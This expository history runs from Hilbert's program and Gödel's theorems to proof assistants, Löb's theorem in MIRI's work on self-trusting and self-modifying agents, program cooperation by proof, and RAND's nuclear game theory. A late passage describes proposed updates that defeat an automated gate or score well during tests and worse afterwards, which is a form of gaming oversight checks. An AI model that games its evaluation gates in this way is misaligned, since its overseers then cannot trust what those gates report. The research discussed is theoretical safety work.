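In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a method that cannot be carried out within Peano arithmetic. The method relies on orderings in which anyone who keeps moving to earlier positions must eventually stop. One such ordering lists the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 0 after all of them. The first step back from 0 lands on some ordinary number, perhaps a million, which leaves fewer than a million further steps. The descent therefore ends, though nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Much longer orderings have the same property, and mathematicians label the positions in them with ordinals. The first position after all the ordinary numbers is ω, and far beyond it come ω to the power ω, then ω to the power of that, and so on. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is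 ε₀.

Gentzen published a version of his consistency proof in 1938. In it, every supposed proof of a contradiction has an ordinal below ε₀, and a mechanical procedure converts it into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. A single contradiction would therefore start an endless descent through the ordinals, which is impossible. Peano arithmetic can prove that descents end below any one finite tower of ω's, but it cannot prove this for all the towers at once. Gentzen called the principle that all descents below ε₀ end "indisputable", and the rest of his argument is elementary. But to accept the proof, a sceptic about Peano arithmetic has to accept this principle, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

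Other logicians asked how much of mathematics Hilbert's plan could still cover. Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson worked backwards from theorems to the weakest axioms that prove them. One system they studied, WKL₀, deals with infinite sets and proves the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard tool of modern analysis. Yet if WKL₀ proves that for every number x there is a number y with some property that a calculation can check, then primitive recursive arithmetic proves it too. Users of WKL₀ therefore have the guarantee that Hilbert wanted. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that mathematicians can develop most of classical analysis in systems that prove nothing about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic can't prove. Solomon Feferman argued that most, and perhaps all, of the mathematics used in science fits into systems that logicians have similarly reduced to weaker ones. Hilbert's program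 therefore failed for mathematics as a whole, but much less clearly for the parts that physicists and engineers use.

Ulrich Kohlenbach has used tools from this tradition to extract numerical bounds from proofs that seem to contain none. For example, a proof may show that a sequence approaches a limit without showing how fast. Kohlenbach rewrites such proofs using a method that Gödel published in 1958 as part of a consistency proof, and this often yields an explicit bound. In an early case, he started from the classical proof that only one polynomial of a given degree best approximates a curve, and extracted a bound on how far a nearly best polynomial can be from the best one. These are results in ordinary analysis, so proof theory did reach practitioners, though only in a few areas.

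### Artemov's other form of consistency

The logician Sergei Artemov denies that Gödel's second theorem defeated Hilbert's program. His *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) presents what he considers a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He does not dispute Gödel's mathematics, but he thinks the sentence Con expresses more than Hilbert meant by consistency.

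Some structures satisfy every axiom of Peano arithmetic but contain infinitely large elements after the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures Con is false, because an infinitely large element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no real proof corresponds to it. Artemov therefore replaces Con with an infinite series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of one, and so on. To prove the whole series, he requires a procedure that produces a proof of each statement, together with a proof in Peano arithmetic that the procedure always works. He calls the pair a selector proof.

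His own procedure takes a derivation and finds an upper bound on the complexity of its formulas. It then defines truth for formulas up to that bound and shows, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the derivation does not contain it. Derivations with more complex formulas need a new definition of truth, because no single definition in arithmetic covers every formula.

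Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought logicians had long known constructions of this kind, and saw no new philosophical insight in them. The philosopher Riki Heck objected that even an inconsistent theory can pass the test. Grobner's version of the construction shows why. His procedure checks whether a number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the procedure outputs the calculation that confirms this. If it is, the procedure derives the required statement from 0 = 1, since a contradiction implies everything. The procedure works whether or not the theory is consistent, so its existence is no evidence of consistency.

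Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had criticised a notion Artemov did not hold, and Heck answered that Artemov's argument was only an informal proof of that same notion. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, requires a convincing informal proof first, which excludes procedures like Grobner's. He then formalises the proof only to check that it uses no outside assumptions. He adds that defenders of the usual view also rely on informal judgement. For example, Rosser's artificial definition of provability yields a "consistency" sentence that systems can prove about themselves, but everybody agrees to ignore it.

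That is a fair point, but selector proofs do little for Hilbert's program. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves that if T is consistent, so is W. When both are Peano arithmetic, this says only that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then it is consistent, which will not reassure anyone who doubts it. Nor can Peano arithmetic give a selector proof that set theory is consistent, because set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Hilbert wanted to prove strong theories consistent by weaker means, and that remains impossible under Artemov's definition.

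### Working mathematicians

Most mathematicians changed little about how they worked after Gödel's theorems. They kept using infinite sets and the kind of existence proof that Brouwer rejected, without waiting for a proof of consistency. Logicians later found true statements about whole numbers that cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, such as Goodstein's theorem that certain fast-growing sequences always end at zero. Number theorists seldom meet such statements in their work.

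The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little the checking of proofs had changed. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that two months into the review, a referee's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. The referees checked the argument by reading it. The computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed writing it out in a formal system only a decade later. Hilbert's program therefore had little influence on mathematical practice for most of the century, even though it had produced an exact definition of a proof.

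### The decision problem

Hilbert also wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether any given statement of logic is a theorem. Someone who had such a method would only need to present it, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition of a mechanical method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians had used the idea since antiquity without defining it. In 1936 Church and Turing independently published definitions, which turned out to be equivalent, and used them to prove that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist.

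Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and follows a finite table of instructions. A common modern version of his argument assumes that some machine H can always determine whether a given machine eventually stops on a given input. One could then build a machine that takes a description of any machine, uses H to predict whether that machine stops when given its own description, and does the opposite. Given its own description, the new machine would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. A formula of logic can describe a machine's run, so a method for deciding whether any given formula is a theorem would provide H. The same limit makes AIXI uncomputable.

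These definitions are a strong case of deconfusion. Gödel had originally proved his result for one formal system and its close relatives. The definitions made "formal system" exact, which allowed logicians to state his theorems for every such system. Turing also described a universal machine that can simulate any other machine from a description on its tape. It is the theoretical model of a programmable computer, although historians disagree about how much it influenced the engineers who built the first computers.

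The program deserves much of the credit, because Hilbert posed the question, and Turing learned of it from Max Newman's lectures in Cambridge. Kripke (2021), in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, derives a result like Gödel's from Hilbert's own approach to consistency proofs. But Church's definition came out of his own foundation for logic, which had turned out to be inconsistent. Emil Post, starting from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, came close to Gödel's theorem in the early 1920s but didn't publish his work. Somebody would probably have defined computation without Hilbert, though perhaps later.

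### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. In Lean, a widely used one, each statement corresponds to a data type, and a proof is a program of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by checking that the program has the right type.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes proof assistants as narrowing the gap between Hilbert's dream and reality. Two of its examples, both from 2005, use one called Rocq. The first is Georges Gonthier's roughly 60,000-line formalisation of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. The second is CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a formal proof of correctness.

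AI has since removed much of the labour. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted this in *Prediction* (2025), arguing that invented steps do no harm in a formal proof, because the checker rejects them and the AI has to try again. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic also reports that Claude has formalised many of its own new results while working them out. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that AI had settled the conjecture, a previously open problem in quantum computing, and that Lean had checked the proof.

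Programmers benefit as well. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Earlier, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Each of Claude's proofs covers only the property it states. For example, the proof for one library shows that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

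Lean carries out the first half of Hilbert's plan, formalizing mathematics, without the second, a finitary proof of consistency. Claude's proof establishes that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from Lean's three standard axioms and its rules, but users take the consistency of those axioms and rules on trust. Hilbert had hoped to replace that trust with a proof, and he used the same theorem as his example.

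Credit for proof assistants is also harder to assign than credit for the definition of computation. Frege had written formal proofs in 1879, and Russell and Whitehead did so on a large scale before Hilbert's program began. Hilbert's school made proofs objects of mathematical study, and Gentzen devised rules of inference that correspond closely to programs. But Brouwer's followers, whose mathematics Hilbert was trying to make unnecessary, contributed the idea that a proof of an implication is a method for converting a proof of its premise into a proof of its conclusion. From the late 1960s, N. G. de Bruijn, Robin Milner and others turned these ideas into software. They wanted reliable proofs and programs, and could pursue both without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

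## Löb's theorem: the same limit in theories of self-trusting agents

Hilbert wanted to prove mathematical reasoning reliable by elementary means, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ruled that out. MIRI's researchers ran into the same limit, in the form of Löb's theorem (1955), when they asked how an agent could trust a successor that reasons as it does.

### The theorem and its proof

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Leon Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, which could be either provable and true or unprovable and false without obvious contradiction. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), Martin Löb proved that such a sentence is always provable.

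Löb's theorem concerns a system T, such as Peano arithmetic, and any sentence P. If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P. Henkin's sentence meets this condition by construction, so T proves it.

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. Yet anyone who trusts T will accept this implication for every P, even a false one, since a false sentence should have no proof.

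The proof uses the three derivability conditions from the account of Gödel's second theorem and a sentence L, built the same way as G, which T proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P". Suppose T proves that Prov(P) implies P.

1. Because of how L is built, T proves that L implies "if Prov(L), then P".
2. By condition 1, T proves that the statement in step 1 has a proof. Using condition 2 twice, T proves that if Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)) both hold, so does Prov(P).
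3. By condition 3, Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L)). T therefore proves that Prov(L) implies Prov(P).
4. By assumption, Prov(P) implies P, so T proves that Prov(L) implies P.
5. The statement in step 4 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By condition 1, T proves Prov(L). With step 4, this gives P.

Gödel's second theorem follows when P is 0 = 1. Suppose T proves its own consistency, that is, that 0 = 1 has no proof in T. Then T also proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", because an implication holds whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

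### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, which in turn approve building others. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent controls the valves of a water tank and must never let it overflow. It acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It can hand over to a faster controller that follows the same rule, also with proofs in T. The agent is too slow to work through everything the new controller will do, but it knows that the new controller will open a valve only if T proves this safe. To conclude that opening the valve is safe, the agent needs the statement "if T proves that opening this valve is safe, then opening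 it is safe" for every valve at every moment.

By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including one that floods the building. So the old controller must refuse a replacement that differs from it only in speed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. It also arises when an agent rewrites its own code, because the agent cannot vouch even for the reasoning it used before the change.

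Adding an axiom that everything the agent's own system proves is true makes matters worse, because the enlarged system would satisfy Löb's condition for every sentence and so would prove every sentence. Fallenstein and Soares described a related danger in 2014, the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it can justify doing nothing today because it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure the button gets pressed. Each later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

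### A chain of weaker systems

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each agent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and T₃ for T₂. Suppose the first controller of the tank uses T₃.

1. It considers a successor that uses T₂ and acts only when T₂ proves the action safe. T₃ has axioms by which T₂'s theorems are true, so T₃ proves that the successor's actions will be safe. The first controller hands over.
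2. The second controller approves a third that uses T₁, for the same reason.
3. The third approves a fourth that uses T₀.
4. The fourth cannot approve another controller that uses T₀. It could hand over only to one that uses a fragment of Peano arithmetic.

Löb's theorem doesn't interfere with the first three steps, because no system is used to justify trust in itself. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand replacements. But the designers have to fix the number in advance, and each controller can prove less than the one that built it. For example, T₁ proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which T₀ cannot. The loss would hardly matter for valves, but it is an odd property for agents meant to improve themselves.

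One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers suggested a finite chain like this when the foundation reviewed MIRI's papers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI had no plan to run such agents and so was not "just unwilling to pick a big number". He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the best existing models of reasoning, which cannot handle an agent's reasoning about itself, and he thought that treating the symptom would not explain the gap. This is a reasonable defence of the research, although he concedes that the obstacle has a workable remedy.

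### Other ways round

Fallenstein's method of parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed number with a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. If κ is greater than zero, an agent may assume that whatever its successor proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Every agent in the chain can then use the same system. Suppose the new controller will act only if it can prove that the tank will stay within its limits for κ steps afterwards. The old controller can rely on κ − 1 of those steps and add the one step it has checked itself, for a total of κ. However, no controller can prove that the tank will never overflow. Someone outside the system can conclude this by seeing that the argument works for every value of κ.

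Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied systems that assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. They proved that such a system can be accurate about its own probabilities to within an arbitrarily small margin of error, but not exactly. For example, the system gives a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is less than one half" a probability of exactly one half, but cannot determine which side of one half that probability is on. Nobody could compute with the system in practice. Soares and Fallenstein also reported that many of Gödel's obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics.

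In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a principle of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" in HOL4, a software proof assistant for higher-order logic. To do so, they assumed the existence of an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. This let them build a model of the logic inside the logic, so a stronger system was once again used to justify a weaker one. An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy pointed out that they had not tried the principle on any self-updating program. Soares agreed, and said that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. He added that MIRI wanted to encourage specialists in program verification to make tools for systems that change themselves, not to build AI out of theorem provers.

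Some proposals restrict the agent instead. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) lets the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post by Abram Demski, similarly preferred to assume that one level of the learning algorithm stays fixed and see how capable a system could still become. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of belief. Its agents do not always know whether they know something, so the analogue of the third derivability condition fails and Löb's theorem no longer follows. This may suit agents whose beliefs rest on evidence, but it cannot help an agent that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, because provability there satisfies the third condition whatever logic describes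 the agent.

### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents who reason that way would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched the first tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper's sense, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

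Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, with a response to every possible observation. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it thinks, then for every plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later choice to trust. A powerful machine also could not work out every response in advance.

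The other version chooses each response separately, and here the agent may have good reason to rewrite itself. In one example, the agent chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to choose red on the other occasion will choose red on this one too, and ends up with $5. A theorem about trust has to assume that such coordination failures do not occur.

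The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how good its later choice will be, or overestimates it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you know the move. They admit that this assumption nearly violates the principle that an agent cannot predict a smarter successor. They also limit each self-modification to one response, and they say that theorems of this kind "have a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, replaces exact knowledge of the later choice's value with estimates whose errors shrink on average as the agent learns, but it requires further assumptions about how separate choices affect one another. Logical uncertainty, which the 2014 agenda listed as a separate topic, has replaced Löb's theorem as the main difficulty in this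 work.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

The most striking result of this research is a by-product in which Löb's theorem helps the agents. Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma are programs that read each other's code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against the same program with different spacing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a better program, FairBot, which Bárász and colleagues analysed in 2014. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

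Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem likely to wait for each other forever. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each program will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves that Prov(P) implies P. By Löb's theorem it proves P, so both programs cooperate. The tank controller could not get the same kind of implication, because a proof that a valve is safe does not make it safe, whereas a proof of P makes the FairBots cooperate. FairBot also cannot be exploited, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about what programs do.

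FairBot as described may search forever, so Andrew Critch studied a version that searches only proofs of up to k symbols. Löb's theorem does not apply directly, because the proof that both programs cooperate must fit within the limit. Critch proved a bounded form of the theorem and concluded that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. According to Levine, how large k must be is still an open problem.

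Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified an exact proof system for bounded programs and checked their results in Lean. They also settled an open problem about what happens when Critch's program plays its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. Critch's program never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

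These results give exact answers to a question outside classical game theory, and they explain how programs that are not copies of each other can cooperate. They have been less useful in practice so far. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in most realistic settings an agent has only partial access to its opponent's workings. A program can also cooperate without using proofs, by simulating its opponent and responding to the result, as long as it sometimes acts without simulating so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

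### Systems that do not act on proofs

The most common objection to the Löbian obstacle is that real AI systems do not choose actions by proving theorems. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers expected agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it helps. Another thought an agent could avoid the obstacle by judging its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. For example, the tank controller's proof is worthless if the pipes have rusted.

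Soares accepted much of this. He thought that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. He defended proof as a toy model of trust, chosen because logic is the main tool mathematicians have for making statements about what a program will do. He also argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable ideal will probably not work well either. Soares and Fallenstein had given a more practical reason for starting with logic. People use formal methods for software that must be extremely reliable, such as autopilots, and an agent might do the same before making a risky change to itself.

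The demand for near-certainty makes most sense when an agent changes itself repeatedly. If an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. This justifies very reliable checks, but a check can be very reliable without the agent proving that its own system is sound.

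Self-reference does cause trouble outside logic, as Soares maintained. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) considered an automated gate that must accept or reject each proposed update to an agent. The gate could be a test suite or a reward model, and nothing in the set-up has to search for proofs. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and the current program is bad. Someone proposes an update that contains a copy of the gate. The update uses this copy to check its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts the update and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate has therefore either accepted a bad update or rejected a good one. A gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it is allowed to err a third of the time.

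The theorem rules out only a gate that never accepts a bad update and never rejects a good one. A cautious gate can still avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting good ones more often. Moser and colleagues also show that if the gate runs a finite list of candidates for a limited time, it can reliably find one that scores better within that limit. They then construct a series of updates that each raise the score within the limit but lower the true score. That kind of failure doesn't require self-reference, because an update can do better during the test and worse afterwards.

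## Game theory and nuclear strategy: exact solutions with unknown inputs

The prisoner's dilemma, the game in which two FairBots cooperate by proof, dates from a 1950 experiment at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. RAND's mathematicians hoped to make military strategy exact using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their theorems were correct, but applying them to nuclear war required numbers that nobody could supply.

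### Minimax and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs are utilities, and each player tries to maximise its expected utility. In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses.

Suppose a bomber can attack one of two targets, worth 3 and 1 to both sides, and the defender has one fighter, which can fully protect one target. The attacker scores the target's value if it is unprotected and 0 otherwise. If the defender protects the valuable target with probability q, attacking it yields 3(1 − q) on average and attacking the other yields q. These are equal when q is 3/4, and the attacker then averages 3/4 whichever target it chooses. The attacker can also guarantee an average of 3/4 by attacking the valuable target with probability 1/4. It usually attacks the lesser target because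 the fighter is more likely to be protecting the valuable one.

In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which established that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a solution like this. If both players can randomize their choices, the highest average payoff that one can guarantee equals the lowest that the other can hold them to. A player who randomizes optimally can announce the probabilities beforehand without reducing this guarantee.

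In 1950 John Nash analysed games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. But a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a player who follows one is not guaranteed the equilibrium payoff if the others don't.

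### Duels and air battles

The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub, 2016) recounts that the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed an index of "military worth" that would combine an operation's gains and losses, and had referred his readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. RAND's chief mathematician, John Williams, steered his staff towards games that might help with air warfare. *Games and Simulations* (Dalkey, 1964), a talk by a RAND researcher, gives two reasons for the staff's early hopes for game theory. It was the first model that suited a conflict in which an opponent partly controls the outcome. A minimax strategy was also safe, since an enemy who played badly could only help the side using it.

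A typical problem was the duel, in which two fighter planes approach each other with one shot each, and their chances of hitting rise as the distance shrinks. If each pilot can tell when the other has fired, a pilot who fires first and misses will lose, because the opponent can wait until a hit is certain. The first shot therefore decides the duel, and each pilot should fire when their own chance of hitting equals the opponent's chance of missing. For equally good pilots, this is when each has a 50% chance of hitting.

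In a silent duel, neither pilot knows whether the other has fired. If each pilot's chance of hitting rises steadily from zero to one, each should fire at a random moment, but never before that chance reaches one third.

The mathematicians also studied pursuit, including submarines hunting submarines. By 1950 they had solved general games of attack and defence. They also modelled an air war over a theatre of operations, first running a large sample of strategies on an IBM 701 computer and later solving a simplified version exactly. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) derives the best way for each side to divide its aircraft among raids on enemy planes, air defence and support for ground troops.

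In such problems the two sides' interests really are opposed, and engineers can estimate a weapon's chance of hitting. Even so, Dalkey admitted that the results were not "an overwhelming story". Military work on game theory had "died down to a trickle", partly because realistic games were too hard to solve even on the most powerful computers. As a more useful by-product, the theory of zero-sum games became a special case of the general theory of optimisation, which planners use to allocate limited resources.

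### The Flood–Dresher experiment

In January 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested whether people play Nash equilibria. Two people played the same game 100 times for pennies and communicated only through their choices (Roth 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*). According to an anecdote by Barkley Rosser that Econlib (2013) reprinted, one player was the economist Armen Alchian and the other was a mathematician.

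As in any prisoner's dilemma, defecting paid better in each round, so in the only equilibrium both players defect every time. Mutual defection throughout would have earned the first player nothing and the second 50 cents. Mutual cooperation throughout would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 and 65 cents. The first player cooperated in 68 rounds and the second in 78, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. These totals and the earnings together determine how often each outcome occurred.

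| First player | Second player | Payoffs in cents (first, second) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | ½, 1 | 60 |
| cooperates | defects | −1, 2 | 8 |
| defects | cooperates | 1, −1 | 18 |
| defects | defects | 0, ½ | 14 |

The players were at the equilibrium in only 14 rounds. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. The first player defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

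Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium and for a tendency to split the difference. Nash objected that the players were playing one long game with 100 moves. Constant defection is still the only exact equilibrium of that game, because neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. But if both players cooperate until the other defects and defect from then on, their strategies are very close to an equilibrium. If the game has no fixed end, these strategies are an exact equilibrium.

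Nash's objection is strong, and a single pair of players is thin evidence. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, discussed other experiments that found little cooperation and attributed the contradictory results to differences in technique. The lasting contribution of Flood and Dresher's experiment was the game itself. They hoped someone would find a better theory of such games, but nobody resolved the dilemma to their satisfaction.

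### Payoffs for a nuclear war

General nuclear war is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose almost everything. Dalkey showed how much the best strategy then depends on the payoffs. Suppose each side can aim at the enemy's weapons or its cities, and enough weapons will survive any attack to destroy the attacker's cities. If all that matters is which side is ruined, aiming at cities is better when the enemy aims at weapons and no worse when the enemy aims at cities, so both sides aim at cities and both are destroyed.

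Dalkey then assumed that losses matter more to a country as they approach the level from which it could not recover. In his symmetrical example, each side now aimed 37.5 per cent of its force at the other's weapons, and neither suffered critical damage. Changing the assumption about what governments care about had changed the result from mutual destruction to a limited war. Dalkey warned that his payoffs were probably a vast oversimplification.

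Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of chicken, which has the same weakness. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither yields, they collide and each gets −D, where D is greater than 1.

Suppose the other driver stands firm with probability p. The expected payoff is then −p for yielding and (1 − p) − pD for standing firm. These are equal when pD = 1, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver stands firm with probability 1/D. The chance of a collision is therefore 1/D², which is one in a hundred if D is 10 and one in a million if D is 1,000.

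Nobody could measure D, which compares a nuclear war with backing down in a particular crisis. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would be to find the greatest risk of war that a leader would run to avoid backing down, but that is close to what the strategist wanted to calculate. Each side would also need to know the other's D, because each driver's probability of standing firm must leave the other driver indifferent. The game also has two other equilibria, in which one driver always stands firm and the other always yields. Nash's definition gives no reason to expect one of the three over the others.

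In 1954, RAND's mathematicians ran a game that tried to quantify the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reproduces their table of losses, in which a hydrogen-bomb attack destroys 30 to 60 per cent of a country's capital and 15 to 40 per cent of its population. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied both. The designers never found usable measures of human behaviour for the game's matrices. RAND's social scientists responded with a game that relied on the players' knowledge and judgement, and no player in it used a nuclear weapon. The State Department and several universities adopted the social scientists' game.

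### Systems analysis and the bomber bases

RAND's best-known strategic study relied on systems analysis, which compares whole plans by their costs and effects under a range of assumptions. In 1953 and 1954 Albert Wohlstetter, Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen compared ways of basing the Air Force's bombers. They found that a surprise attack could destroy many bombers kept overseas, and recommended basing the bombers in the United States and using foreign airfields mainly for refuelling. Like game theorists, they asked how the enemy would respond, but they worked from distances, costs and likely damage, and did not need to know how much Soviet leaders feared a war.

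The public often confused game theory with systems analysis. In 1991 Wohlstetter called the popular idea that RAND scientists used game theory to reach authoritative decisions "a vast exaggeration", as *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports. The historian Robert Leonard came to a similar conclusion. People at RAND repeatedly said that game theory helped systems analysis by providing qualitative insight, for example into the credibility of threats, rather than numerical solutions. Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) portrays RAND's analysts as trying to impose a rational order on nuclear war. That portrayal may well be accurate, but the analysts could have tried to impose such an order without solving games.

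### Schelling's change of direction

The economist Thomas Schelling thought game theorists had started from the wrong case. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) called the theory's promise for international strategy "so far unfulfilled" and proposed treating zero-sum games as one extreme and games of pure coordination as the other. In a pure coordination game, the players want the same thing, but each has to guess how the other will try to get it. In his example, Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. The game is zero-sum if Holmes wins when they choose differently and Moriarty wins when they choose alike. It is pure coordination if both win by choosing alike. If both want to meet but prefer different stations, they have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Schelling put most wars, strikes and threats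 in this mixed class.

In mixed games, a player can gain by giving up a choice. If one driver in chicken visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must choose between −1 for yielding and −D for crashing, and will yield for any D greater than 1. This argument depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it still works when nobody knows the exact value of D.

Schelling reasoned about deterrence in the same way. If one country is too capable of a surprise attack, its enemy may strike first for fear of losing its own weapons. Both sides can therefore be safer if each could still retaliate after being attacked. Schelling developed these ideas with Morton Halperin in a 1961 book on arms control, and defenders of game theory point to them as the theory's real contribution to nuclear policy.

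Schelling's 1980 preface contains some evidence for this defence. John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament, told Schelling that he had not understood that conflict and common interest could be inseparable until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*. This is deconfusion in MIRI's sense, and it happened to someone who had held high office. But it required no theorem, and the formal theory had less effect. Schelling wrote in 1960 that existing theory had given deterrence policymakers little or no help. Twenty years later he thought he had been wrong to hope that game theorists would turn to practical problems. One journal editor had made him remove a few two-by-two payoff tables to avoid intimidating readers.

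The historian Paul Erickson also sees the theory's influence mainly in its vocabulary, describing it in *The World the Game Theorists Made* as a common, flexible language for strategists, social scientists and biologists. The biologists may have had the better use for it. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to fights between animals, using a game with the same structure as chicken. Their payoffs were numbers of offspring, which biologists can at least estimate, and natural selection took the place of rational choice.

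### The critics

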